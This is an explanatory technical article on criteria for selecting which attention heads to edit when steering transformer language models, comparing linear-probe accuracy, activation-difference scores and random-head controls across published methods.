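# Criteria for choosing which attention heads to intervene on in language models

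## Attention heads, edits to them and the need for a ranking

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each layer runs many heads in parallel. Several methods change a model's behaviour, such as how truthful or flattering its answers are, by editing the outputs of only a few heads. These methods use a selection criterion to score every head, then edit the highest-scoring ones.

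Models such as Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B, with about 7 billion parameters, have 32 layers of 32 heads, which makes 1,024 places to edit. Most methods edit far fewer. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) changed 48 heads of LLaMA-7B to make its answers more truthful, and *LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) trained small additions at 16, 32 or 48 heads, depending on the model. Edits are usually limited to a few heads to avoid side effects, since editing a head unrelated to truthfulness can still disturb other abilities. There are more than 10³⁴ ways to pick 16 heads out of 1,024, so trying them all is impossible. Trying the heads one at a time is possible but slow, since each trial means running a benchmark again, and the results may not add up when several edits are combined. A score that is quick to compute for each head makes it possible to choose heads without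 these searches.

### How a head's output reaches the next token

A transformer keeps one vector per token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which represents that token alone, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no computing itself, and layers affect one another only by reading from it and adding to it.

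Within a layer, a head works in three steps. It turns the stream vector at each token into a shorter "value" vector. It gives every token up to the current one a weight, with the weights summing to one. Then it adds up the value vectors in those proportions to produce the head output, z. This vector often has only 64 or 128 entries, whereas the residual stream of Llama 2-7B has 4,096.

The output matrix, W_O, brings z up to full width. Standard descriptions stack the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply that by W_O. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one can cut W_O into blocks, one per head, multiply each head's output by its own block, add the products, and get the same answer. Let x be the stream at a token before the layer, x′ the stream after it, and m the contribution of the layer's other half, a feed-forward network known as the MLP. Then, with h running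 over the heads of the layer:

x′ = x + Σₕ W_O^h z^h + m

Each head thus makes a separate, additive contribution, W_O^h z^h, which an experimenter can change without altering the other heads in that layer. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each item in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

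An edit to a single head has to happen at the input to W_O, where each slice still belongs to one head. This is easy to get wrong in code because common software returns an attention layer's output after the multiplication by W_O, when every coordinate can hold a mixture of all the heads. Zeroing the seventh slice of that output does not remove the seventh head, or any other single head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing implementation.

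A more basic worry is that a computation may not divide neatly into individual heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines transformers trained on synthetic sequences whose target computation is known exactly. In these transformers, the required computation constrains only the sum of the heads' contributions. If ten heads each contribute a little to a behaviour, each could receive an unremarkable score.

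### The edit itself

Most of the edits in question have the form

z ← z + αv

where v is a vector of the same length as z and the number α sets the strength. In fixed-vector steering, v comes from a calculation on activations recorded beforehand, and the same v goes in at every token the model generates. In a trained edit, an optimiser finds the content of the edit by lowering a training loss. Li and colleagues steer with fixed vectors; Yin and colleagues train theirs.

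Heads differ in how much their outputs vary, so the same shift may have little effect on one head's output and overwhelm another's. Li and colleagues therefore measure the standard deviation σ of each head's output along the chosen direction θ, and set v = σθ, with θ scaled to length one. The strength α is then a number of standard deviations, so the same value can be used for all the selected heads.

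Multiplication by W_O^h is linear, so the edit adds the same vector, αW_O^h v, to the residual stream whatever the text, as Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) explain in *COMPASS*. Edits to several heads in a layer sum to one constant vector for that layer. Li and colleagues note that storing this sum in the bias term of the output projection removes the need to intervene while the model runs.

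This makes "editing a head" slightly misleading. A fixed-vector edit doesn't change the head's own computation in that layer, including the weights it gives to earlier tokens. The choice of head determines the layer at which the new vector enters the stream, the directions available to it (a head with 128 output entries can reach at most 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions), and the activations that v comes from.

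Other edits depend on what the head computes. Yin and colleagues multiply z by trained factors in their selection step. An experimenter can also set z to zero or replace it with its value on another input. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) changes where the chosen heads attend, without adding a vector to their outputs. A ranking that suits one of these edits may not suit another.

### Scoring first, editing second

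Yin and colleagues put many of these methods into a common template. A scoring function assigns a number S(l, i) to each head i of each layer l, the K heads with the highest scores become the targets, and the experimenter then chooses v for each target. In inference-time intervention, the method of Li and colleagues, S is the accuracy of a small classifier. In LoFiT, it is the size of a set of trained multipliers. The experimenter usually tunes K along with α, but *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) derives K from the scores by keeping every head whose score is more than two standard deviations above the average over all heads.

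The two halves of the template are separable, so researchers can take the heads from one method and the vectors from another. This lets them test a ranking on its own by keeping the kind of edit fixed and changing only the heads. The template also scores heads individually but edits them together, which assumes that heads that look good alone will work well together. This assumption can fail, for example when the two top heads carry the same information.

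### Contrasts, margins and gradients

Nearly every score starts from contrastive pairs. Each pair consists of two inputs or responses that differ in the target behaviour and as little as possible otherwise. A pair might be a true and a false answer to the same question. *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) uses a reply in verse and a reply in prose to the same request. Recording a head's output on both sides across many pairs gives two sets of vectors. The difference in means, the average of one set minus the average of the other, is a common choice of v.

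Tallini and colleagues stress that a difference in means includes every difference between the two sides of the pairs, whether intended or not. If the true answers in a dataset are longer than the false ones, v will partly be a length vector, and a score built on the same contrast may favour heads that track length.

Some scores also need a measure of what the model does. A convenient one is the log-probability margin. For a prompt x, it takes the model's log-probability for the response that shows the behaviour, y⁺, and subtracts the log-probability for the response that lacks it, y⁻:

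margin = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

For a response of several tokens, each term is a sum over those tokens. Log-probabilities reflect small changes that accuracy often misses. As Huang argues, accuracy cannot fall any further when a model already gets every answer wrong, and a model near 100% accuracy can become much less confident without changing any of its answers.

The gradient of the margin at a head is the rate at which the margin changes with each entry of z. For a small change Δ in z, the margin changes by roughly the dot product of Δ with the gradient. One forward and one backward pass through the network yield the gradient at all 1,024 heads, so gradient-based scores take little compute. The dot-product estimate gets worse as Δ grows, because the later layers are not linear.

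Direct logit attribution multiplies a head's contribution by the unembedding matrix, so it counts only the head's direct effect on the final logits. A gradient taken through the whole network also includes effects that pass through later layers. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) compares the two, and the difference matters most for heads in early layers, because their contributions go through the most further processing.

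### The random-head control

An edit may change a model's behaviour almost regardless of which heads it is applied to. The random-head control tests for this by applying the same edit, constructed in the same way, to the same number of randomly chosen heads. Only the difference between the results for the top-ranked heads and the random heads is evidence for the ranking.

High-scoring heads are often concentrated in a few layers, so comparing them with heads drawn at random from the whole model compares layers as well as heads. *Thought Anchors* (2025) avoids this in a head-removal experiment by randomly drawing the same number of unselected heads from each layer as the selected set has there. Das distinguishes this layer-matched control from a looser, band-matched one, which draws from the whole range of layers that the selected heads span. For models that process images as well as text,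 *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) adds a tighter match, in which each substitute head also gives a similar share of its attention to the image. If a ranking beats a draw from any layer but only ties with a layer-matched draw, it has identified good layers but not good heads within them.

Comparison with a single random set of heads is weak evidence because random sets vary. Das uses three to ten draws for the main subset comparisons. Huang uses 1,000, which takes almost no extra compute because that control averages single-head effects the experiment has already measured. By contrast, a control for editing many heads at once needs a fresh run of the model for every draw. Huang also selects heads on one half of the examples and evaluates them on the other half, because some of the hundreds of candidates will score high by luck, and testing them on the same examples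 would not reveal this.

### Three questions behind a score

A high score can mean that a head's output carries readable information about the behaviour, which makes the behaviour decodable at that head. It can mean that the model's output depends on the head, so that replacing or removing z changes what the model writes. Or it can mean that a given edit at the head changes behaviour as wanted. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, similarly distinguish reading a variable from a model's activations from controlling behaviour with it. Huang arranges causal claims on a ladder, with decodability one rung below an intervention effect and a full account of the head's mechanism at the top.

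A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the others. On decodability, Dutta and colleagues argue that one can compute a difference in means at any head, and that the calculation does not involve later layers. Those layers may ignore the information or get it from somewhere else. Dependence does not guarantee that an edit will work either. A head may matter because it fetches something specific to the text, such as a name from earlier in the prompt. Removing its output breaks the answer, but a constant vector cannot replace content that changes from one prompt to the next. An edit can also succeed at a head the model does not ordinarily rely on, because later layers receive αW_O^h v through the residual stream regardless of which head's block produced it.

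The four families of score line up with the questions as follows.

| Family of score | What it measures at a head | Question it answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-probe accuracy | How well a linear classifier separates the two sides of a contrast, given z | Is the behaviour readable here? |
| Activation differences | How far z differs between the two sides | Is the behaviour readable here? |
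| Patching, knockout and gradient estimates | How much the model's output changes, or would change, when z changes | Does the output depend on this head? |
| Learned scalings | How strongly training turns z up or down to lower a loss | Does an edit here change behaviour as wanted? (for rescaling only) |

Some scores are closer to a neighbouring row than the table suggests. A gradient score that uses the vector v one plans to add already predicts the effect of that edit, but reliably only while α is small. Learned scalings come from trying out an edit, but the edit scales many heads together. Each head's score is the size of its multiplier, which may not match the benefit of editing that head alone.

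Most scores predict only indirectly how well adding a vector at the chosen heads will work, and their accuracy may depend on where the vector comes from. Fixed-vector steering needs heads where the precomputed vector v works as it is. Training instead optimizes v for the chosen heads, so in principle it can compensate for a poor choice of heads.

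## Ranking heads by linear-probe accuracy

Linear-probe accuracy is the selection criterion in inference-time intervention, the 2023 method that many later papers use as their baseline.

### Inference-time intervention step by step

Li and colleagues start from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question has on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers, for a total of 5,918 question-answer pairs labelled true or false. They run every pair through LLaMA-7B and record each head's output z at the last token, where the head has access to the whole answer. This gives 1,024 datasets, one per head, with the same labels but different vectors.

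For each head they then fit a linear probe, here a logistic regression, on four fifths of the pairs:

p(true) = sigmoid(w · z)

Here w holds one weight per entry of z, and the sigmoid function turns the weighted sum into a probability. The head's score is the probe's accuracy on the remaining fifth, where an answer counts as "true" if p is above one half. Li and colleagues then push the 48 most accurate heads by α standard deviations along a chosen direction. For the main steering results, they choose heads and directions on one half of the questions, test on the other half, and then swap the halves.

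The probe on the best head, number 18 in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy, while probes on many other heads stayed near chance. Li and colleagues put chance at 50%, but a probe that always answered "false" would score about 56%, because false answers outnumber true ones. A probe trained on the outputs of all the heads together reached only 84.4%, so one head carried nearly all the linearly readable information.

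"Inference-Time Intervention" (Li et al., 2023) tested whether selecting heads was worthwhile. Its main measure multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without edits, 35.4% with all heads edited and 42.3% with only the top 48 heads edited, with each edit at its best strength. Another method ranked single coordinates by the size of their weights in a probe trained on all heads together, then edited as many coordinates as 48 heads contain. This made more answers truthful (55.3%, against 45.1% for whole heads), but many were uninformative, so the combined score was only 39.2%.

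This is good evidence for editing a few whole heads instead of all of them, but weaker evidence for choosing them by probe accuracy, because the comparison doesn't include 48 random heads. The results also come from an early open model. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to newer models in *REAL*, and it sometimes lowered MC1, the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than any of the false ones. MC1 fell from 38.6% to 36.7% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 39.5% to 30.7% on Qwen2.5-7B. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the cause is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, but they did not test this.

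### What accuracy measures and what it leaves out

A simple model helps here. Suppose a head's outputs on true and false answers form two Gaussian clouds of equal size, with means μ⁺ and μ⁻ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best linear classifier then has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), and its accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and

d² = (μ⁺ − μ⁻)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

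d is the distance between the means divided by the spread around them. Multiplying all of a head's outputs by 100 leaves d unchanged, so accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the outputs. Two heads can both score 80% even if one adds a hundred times more to the residual stream. The edit is scaled to the standard deviation of a head's outputs, so the weaker head also gets a smaller edit, and including it among the 48 selected heads may have little effect.

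The formula also explains why Li and colleagues use the probe to rank heads but not to steer them. The factor Σ⁻¹ turns w away from directions in which the outputs are noisy. This helps classification, but moving along w is then not the same as moving from the false cloud to the true one. Steering along w gave a combined score of 34.8%, against 42.3% for the difference in means. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports a larger gap from steering one layer of Llama-3.1-70B to make it use tools less. The probe's AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, was 1.000. Steering along the probe's direction still left average tool use at 1.235, against 0.235 with the difference in means.

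Swapping a probe's two labels reverses its direction, w, but leaves its accuracy unchanged. A head can therefore score well even if pushing it towards its "true" mean makes the model's answers worse. Dutta and colleagues give this as one reason why intervening on probe-selected heads can do damage. In their tests on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, inference-time intervention cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 40.8% to 23.6% and that of Qwen3-4B from 53.8% to 30.6%. The choice of heads may not be the only cause, because their version of the method also steers along the probe's direction.

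A probe is trained on z alone, so its accuracy cannot show whether later layers use the information. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested how much this matters by restricting probes to the directions with the largest effect on later computation. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering with the restricted probes worked much better, particularly in early and middle layers. The unrestricted probes had evidently been using directions that predict the concept but barely affect the output. The experiment compared directions within whole layers, but there is a similar gap for single heads, where the correlation between a head's probe rank and its causal effect can be close to zero.

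### When hundreds of heads score 100%

Probe accuracy differs between heads on TruthfulQA, but with an easier contrast it can fail to distinguish between them at all. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) document this in *RealControlBench* for Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads. They wanted to make the model follow a formatting rule, such as writing in lowercase, without mentioning the rule in the prompt.

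Each of their contrastive pairs is a question with an added instruction, such as "Answer in lowercase", and the same question without it. Neither version includes an answer. They record the head outputs at the last token before the model starts writing, train one probe per head, and measure its accuracy on 40 validation examples. The median accuracy across heads was 100% for each of the five rules.

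| Rule | Heads at 100% | Success, unsteered | Success, 48 probe-selected heads | Success, best residual-stream vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 745 | 0% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One sentence | 682 | 0% | 0.5% | 71% |
| No commas | 705 | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| End with a question | 643 | 16% | 15.5% | 15% |
| End with "Hope this helps!" | 650 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fixed-ending rule in the last row is the clearest example of the problem. 650 heads classify the validation examples perfectly, the method edits 48 of them, and the model never produces the ending. More than 10⁷⁰ different sets of 48 heads would have scored perfectly, so the choice depends entirely on how the code breaks ties. In the benchmark's safety task, Cai and colleagues break ties by layer number and then head number. Here, that tie-break would fill most or all of the 48 places from one end of the network.

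Every steering method in the benchmark, including those that don't select heads, scored zero on the fixed ending on all three models, so the 0.0% should not be attributed to the tie. A constant vector may be a poor way to produce an exact sentence at the end of a reply. The lowercase rule is a better test because Qwen3-8B can be steered towards lowercase. Adding a vector to the residual stream worked for 82% to 89.5% of questions, depending on how Cai and colleagues computed the vector, while editing 48 of the 745 tied heads never worked at any strength they tried. But the two methods differ in the place and scale of the edit as well as the selection rule, so isolating the effect of the ranking would require steering other sets of 48 heads in the same way.

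The ties probably come from a surface cue. One side of every pair contains an extra sentence, and any head that picks up a trace of it can separate the two sides. The probe then detects that an instruction is present, which is much easier than finding where the model carries out the instruction to write in lowercase. Cai and colleagues consider such shortcuts plausible but note that they cannot be identified from the scores alone. The counts for five quite different rules are similar, all between 643 and 745, which fits this explanation.

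The small validation set adds to the problem, since accuracy on 40 examples moves in steps of 2.5 percentage points. In the Gaussian model, a head with d = 6 has a true accuracy of 99.87% and would classify all 40 examples correctly about 95% of the time. A head with d = 12 separates the two sides twice as widely but would usually get the same score.

### Controls, harder examples and continuous scores

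Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* as a check on probes used to study grammar. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained a probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

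Subtracting control accuracy can reverse a ranking. In ELMo, an early language model, linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Much of the first layer's accuracy may have come from recognising individual words. Rankings of heads could reverse in the same way if some heads score well only because they encode the identity of a word or the topic of a question.

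The control has to match the suspected shortcut. Shuffling the labels example by example leaves nothing to memorise that carries over to new examples, so held-out accuracy drops to around chance at every head, and subtracting it hardly changes the ranking. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses more targeted controls. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed, and they could rely on position because states from early in the chain succeed more often. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and the real probes outperformed this second control by a mean AUROC of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

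Neither kind of control would remove the extra sentence from the prompts in RealControlBench. One could instead contrast "Answer in lowercase" with a different instruction attached to the same question, so that the presence of an instruction no longer distinguishes the two prompts. *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) uses this kind of matching to select heads for truthfulness, with pairs of responses that share style, logic and length.

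Testing the probe on a different kind of example from those it was trained on also helps. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calls a property weakly decodable if a probe works on new examples of the same kind, and strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still works after the inputs have been altered to change the property. Validation accuracy in inference-time intervention measures only weak decodability. This matters for truthfulness because earlier truth probes failed even on negated statements, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

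A continuous score is the easiest way to break ties between heads with the same accuracy. Log-loss is the average of −log p over the validation examples, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. It keeps falling as the probe becomes more confident in the correct labels, so it can separate heads that all have 100% accuracy. But when a head separates the two classes perfectly, making the probe's weight vector w longer drives the training loss towards zero, so for a fair comparison every probe needs the same regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and inputs on the same scale. Another option is the classifier's margin, measured as the average distance of the examples from the probe's boundary. In raw units, it also reflects the size of the signal. AUROC is less useful here because, like accuracy, it reaches its maximum once the two classes separate completely.

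If the pairs contain a surface cue, though, the heads that carry that cue most clearly will rank highest under a finer score, so improving the pairs should come before refining the score. Cai and colleagues recommend using examples that control for such cues and choosing heads by the measured effect of an edit on held-out data.

### Do richer classifiers choose better heads?

A linear probe can miss information that a head encodes nonlinearly, so some researchers have tried stronger classifiers, but these can also memorise more. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a probe with a hidden layer was barely more accurate than a linear one (97.3% against 97.2%), but it scored 92.8% on the random tags, where the linear probe scored 71.2%.

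A non-linear classifier can also give a high score to a head that has no useful vector for the edit. If only a non-linear classifier can tell the two sides apart at that head, their means may be nearly identical, and the difference in means is then mostly noise.

Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues nevertheless got better results by adding a hidden layer to the probe in *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024). Their method, NL-ITI, also averages head outputs over the last few tokens of an answer, both to train the probe and to compute the steering vector. On LLaMA-2-7B, MC1 was 33.5% without steering, 36.4% with the original method and 50.2% with NL-ITI. They report a relative improvement of over 16% on the original method, but the figures in their table give 38%.

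Not all of that gain comes from choosing better heads. Averaging alone, with a linear probe, gave 43.0%, but it changes the vector as well as the ranking. The new probe alone gave 40.8%, which is the fairest estimate of what better classification contributed. Even then, the KL divergence, which measures how far the edit shifts next-token probabilities on ordinary text, was 1.40, compared with 0.40 for the original method. A stronger intervention may therefore explain part of the improvement. Larger probes did worse, probably because they overfitted the small dataset.

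Zhan and colleagues use a more elaborate method, REAL, originally released as DEAL. It trains a vector-quantised autoencoder for each head. This network compresses z into a short code and reconstructs z from it. The encoder halves the length of z, cuts the result into eight pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest of 32 learned vectors. An extra term in the training loss pulls examples with the same label together and pushes the others apart. Two small recurrent networks then learn which codes are typical of truthful and untruthful answers. The difference between their log-probabilities classifies new examples, and the resulting AUROC is the head's score. Training takes about 50 seconds per head, or about 14 hours for 1,024 heads trained one after another.

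Across seven models, REAL achieved relative gains in MC1 of 10% to 82% over the original method. The 82% gain is misleading because the original method had lowered MC1 on that model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 40.2% to 24.5%. With REAL, the model scored 44.4%, about four points above its unsteered score.

REAL also intervenes more strongly on higher-scoring heads, but Zhan and colleagues tested a version with equal strengths on Llama2-7B-Chat, which comes close to isolating the effect of head choice. With ten heads, this version reached 37.6%, compared with 31.4% for heads chosen by linear probes. With all 1,024 heads, where ranking no longer matters, both methods reached 17.8%, which suggests that the rest of the edit was the same.

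REAL's advantage over the linear-probe ranking depends heavily on the intervention strength. With 48 heads and strength 10, the two rankings gave nearly equal results, 35.3% for REAL and 35.2% for the linear probes. At strength 20, REAL's heads gave 38.1% and the linear-probe heads 26.1%. When each ranking is used at its best strength, the difference is about three points. The main benefit of REAL's heads seems to be that they tolerate stronger intervention.

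Both richer classifiers chose heads that worked better than those chosen by linear probes, by a few points when the comparison is reasonably fair. Neither study tested random heads as a baseline, and both used TruthfulQA, so it remains unclear how much of the benefit comes from classification itself. Better classification doesn't guarantee better edits. In *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026), a more expressive probe raised truth detection from about 78% to 84%, but the steered model's scores on mathematics and coding tests hardly changed. That method computes its steering vectors separately from the probe, which limits how much a better probe can help. The choice of heads may matter even less when the edit itself is trained, since random heads can then match probe-selected ones.

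## Ranking heads by activation differences

Heads can also be scored directly by the difference in their mean activations, without training a classifier. Steering with that difference already requires computing it, so the ranking takes little extra computation. The simplest score is the distance between the means. Later versions also account for the spread of a head's outputs, how W_O transforms them, and how they affect which tokens the model produces.

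### The distance between the means

The plain distance between a head's average outputs on the two sides of a contrast is

D = ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

D is in the head's own units, which are partly arbitrary. Multiplying a head's value vectors by ten and dividing its block of W_O by ten makes D ten times larger without changing the model's behaviour. Ranking by D therefore favours heads with large outputs, whether or not the contrast accounts for much of their variation.

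In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a measure similar to D. Their method, SEKA, makes a model attend more to highlighted words by editing key vectors, which help set the attention weights, rather than head outputs. They run the same passage with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one, and measure how far each answer token's key vector moves between the two runs. SEKA edits only the heads where the average movement exceeds a threshold tuned on validation data. Raising the threshold slightly, from 0.16 to 0.18, cuts the number of edited key-value heads in Qwen3-8B from 58 to 31, out of 288.

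If the key vectors move a long way but in a different direction each time, the average of the distances is large, but the distance between the averages is close to zero. A fixed steering vector needs a consistent shift, so D, the distance between averages, suits it better.

Li, Niu and colleagues replaced the learned directions in their method, SEKA, with random ones and tested this version with and without the distance filter. The filter helped in 18 of 25 comparisons across five models. On a pronoun-rewriting task, Qwen3-4B scored 88.7 with the filter and 37.0 without it. But on a test of whether the model accepts a newly stated fact, Qwen3-14B scored 86.3 with the filter and 95.3 without it. The unfiltered version edits every head, so these results mostly concern how many heads to edit. Comparing the filtered heads with a random set of the same size would have tested the ranking.

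*Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* (2024) applies the same idea below the level of heads. It uses mean activation differences to select individual activation entries, then scales the prompt's own activations at those entries, so the size of the edit varies by prompt.

### Dividing by the spread

Dividing the distance D by the spread of the head's outputs removes the arbitrary units and gives a measure very close to a probe's accuracy.

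Let θ be the unit vector pointing from μ⁻ to μ⁺, and project every output onto it. Under the Gaussian assumption already used for probes, the two classes become two bell curves with centres D apart. Suppose both have standard deviation σ and both classes are equally common. The best cut-off is then halfway between the centres, at a distance of D/2 from each. An example falls on the wrong side only if it strays more than D/2 towards the other class, so

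accuracy = Φ(D / 2σ)

Since Φ is an increasing function, ranking heads by D/σ gives the same order as ranking them by this accuracy. The ratio keeps growing after measured accuracy reaches 100%, so it can separate heads that tie on accuracy.

The match with a trained probe is exact only if the outputs vary equally in all directions. Otherwise a probe can do better than Φ(D/2σ), so the two rankings may differ somewhat. Ranking by raw distance can differ from both by much more. For example, a head with D = 10 and σ = 10 ranks above one with D = 1 and σ = 0.2 by raw distance, even though the first allows 69% accuracy and the second over 99%.

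Sampling noise inflates both D and D/σ, because the averages of two finite samples differ even when the true means are equal. If a head has 128 output entries with equal noise in each and carries no information about the contrast, D will still be about 1.1σ with 200 examples per side. That corresponds to an apparent accuracy of 71%. Estimating θ on half of the examples and measuring the separation along it on the other half removes this bias.

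The noise also affects the edit, which usually has length ασ regardless of D. A head with no real difference is therefore shifted by the full amount in a meaningless direction. *IDEEA* (2026) warns that steering at such heads degrades the model without producing the intended change, and uses probe accuracy to exclude them.

### A test of separation against random heads

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, compared heads chosen by their separation with randomly chosen ones. They trained a 3-million-parameter model with 22 attention heads on ChainSearch, a puzzle in which the model combines six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out its whole search, including any backtracking. The researchers then looked for directions that distinguish searches on the right track from the rest.

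These directions were easy to find. Near the end of a search, probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. Nwadike and colleagues then steered with different numbers of heads, chosen either by "CAA separation" or at random, on 512 problems per setting. CAA (contrastive activation addition) here means steering with the difference in means. Choosing by separation had no consistent advantage over random choice, either for the final answer or for whether the next step left the target reachable.

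The paper gives no formula for "separation". It defines the CAA direction as the difference between the class averages, scaled to length one, but the separation score could be the raw distance, the standardised distance or something else. The result therefore doesn't show which version of the score failed.

The experiment is also a weak test of any version of the ranking. Steering failed with every choice of heads, so a good ranking would look no better than a bad one. In one set of tests on 256 problems, the best interventions corrected five answers and spoiled three or four. Even vectors trained directly to make correct answers more likely did not help reliably. The experiment does show that a model can separate correct from incorrect reasoning very clearly without there being a useful place to add a vector.

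### What reaches the residual stream

Neither D nor D/σ takes account of W_O, which may shrink a head's difference to almost nothing or amplify it. The length of the difference after this multiplication,

‖W_O^h (μ⁺ − μ⁻)‖

measures how far the contrast moves the head's contribution to the residual stream. It doesn't depend on the arbitrary units inside the head, since any rescaling of z cancels against W_O. Heads in the same layer are then directly comparable.

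Heads at different depths are still not quite comparable. The residual stream's norm tends to grow as layers add to it, and each layer normalises the stream before using it, so a vector of a given norm has less effect when the stream's norm is large. Dividing the vector's norm by the stream's typical norm at that layer corrects for this, but not for what later layers do with the vector.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, avoid comparing depths by ranking heads within a single layer. Their contrast is between system prompts that induce a persona, such as a sycophantic or a humorous one, and neutral prompts. They first follow the difference in means through the network and find an attention layer after which its direction changes sharply and then stays stable. This is layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B (for five of the six personas) and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each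 head's score is then the dot product of its own written difference with the difference in the whole layer's attention output:

sₕ = ⟨W_O^h Δₕ, Σⱼ W_O^j Δⱼ⟩

where Δₕ is the difference in means at head h. The scores in a layer add up to the squared length of the layer's total difference, so each one is that head's share of the total. A head that writes a large difference against the rest of the layer gets a negative score, whereas a plain norm would rank it highly.

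Three heads stood out in each model, and they were largely the same for all six personas. Adding the persona vector at only those heads strengthened the persona with less damage to coherence than adding it to the residual stream. This supports steering at a few heads, but the comparison did not test this way of ranking heads against another.

### Aligning the difference with an output

A head can write a large vector that has little to do with the wanted behaviour. The last refinement is to pick a direction u in the residual stream that stands for the wanted output and measure how much of the head's vector lies along it. Three invented heads show how much the choice of score can matter, with u scaled to length one:

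| Head | D | σ | D/σ | Length after W_O | Part along u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |

Head A has the largest raw distance, head B has the best separation, and head C has the largest effect on the residual stream. Ranking by probe accuracy would select B, but moving B towards its "positive" mean pushes the output in the wrong direction.

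COMPASS, the method of Dutta and colleagues, uses a score of this kind to improve answers to mathematics questions. They tell the model to answer directly, without showing its working, and compare the questions it gets right with those it gets wrong. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they use 800 of each. They record every head's output at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and compute θ and σ. Because the two groups contain different questions, θ may partly reflect how hard a question is.

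To get an output direction, they count the first token of each reply. Let p₊ be the distribution of first tokens for correct answers and p₋ the distribution for incorrect ones. With W_U as the unembedding matrix, the target direction and the score are

u = W_Uᵀ (p₊ − p₋)

sₕ = ⟨u, W_O^h σθ⟩

The score estimates how far one unit of steering strength moves the logits towards first tokens that tend to precede correct answers. It is negative for a head whose vector moves them the other way. Unlike the scores above, this one does not contain D, because θ has length one and so gives the direction of the difference but not its size. A head that barely separates the two classes can still rank first if its outputs vary widely and θ lines up with u.

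Like direct logit attribution, the dot product with u covers only the direct path to the logits, which makes it least reliable in early layers. Attribution patching avoids this by weighting the difference with a gradient. Dutta and colleagues accept that their scores rank heads reliably within a layer but not across depths, and they choose heads only from a band of late layers. When they add up the positive scores in each layer, the total stays near zero for the first two thirds of the network and rises sharply in the last few layers. They then test several bands, all ending at the last layer, on 300 separate questions, and steer the eight highest-scoring heads in the best one. In the comparison they report, the best band was the last layer alone (32) for Llama-3.1-8B and the last two layers (35 and 36) for Qwen3-4B.

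This procedure does not show whether middle layers would work as well. The layer totals sum the same scores, which are not comparable across depths, and all the bands tested were in late layers.

### How COMPASS compares with probes and random heads

COMPASS raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, while eight heads chosen by probe accuracy lowered it in eight of them.

| Model | Benchmark | Unsteered | Probe-selected heads | COMPASS |
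|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8% | 73.8% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 81.0% | 68.7% | 85.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.4% | 23.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2% | 71.9% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 81.0% | 44.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 55.2% | 30.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4% | 22.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemma4-12B | SVAMP | 74.7% | 64.0% | 79.3% |
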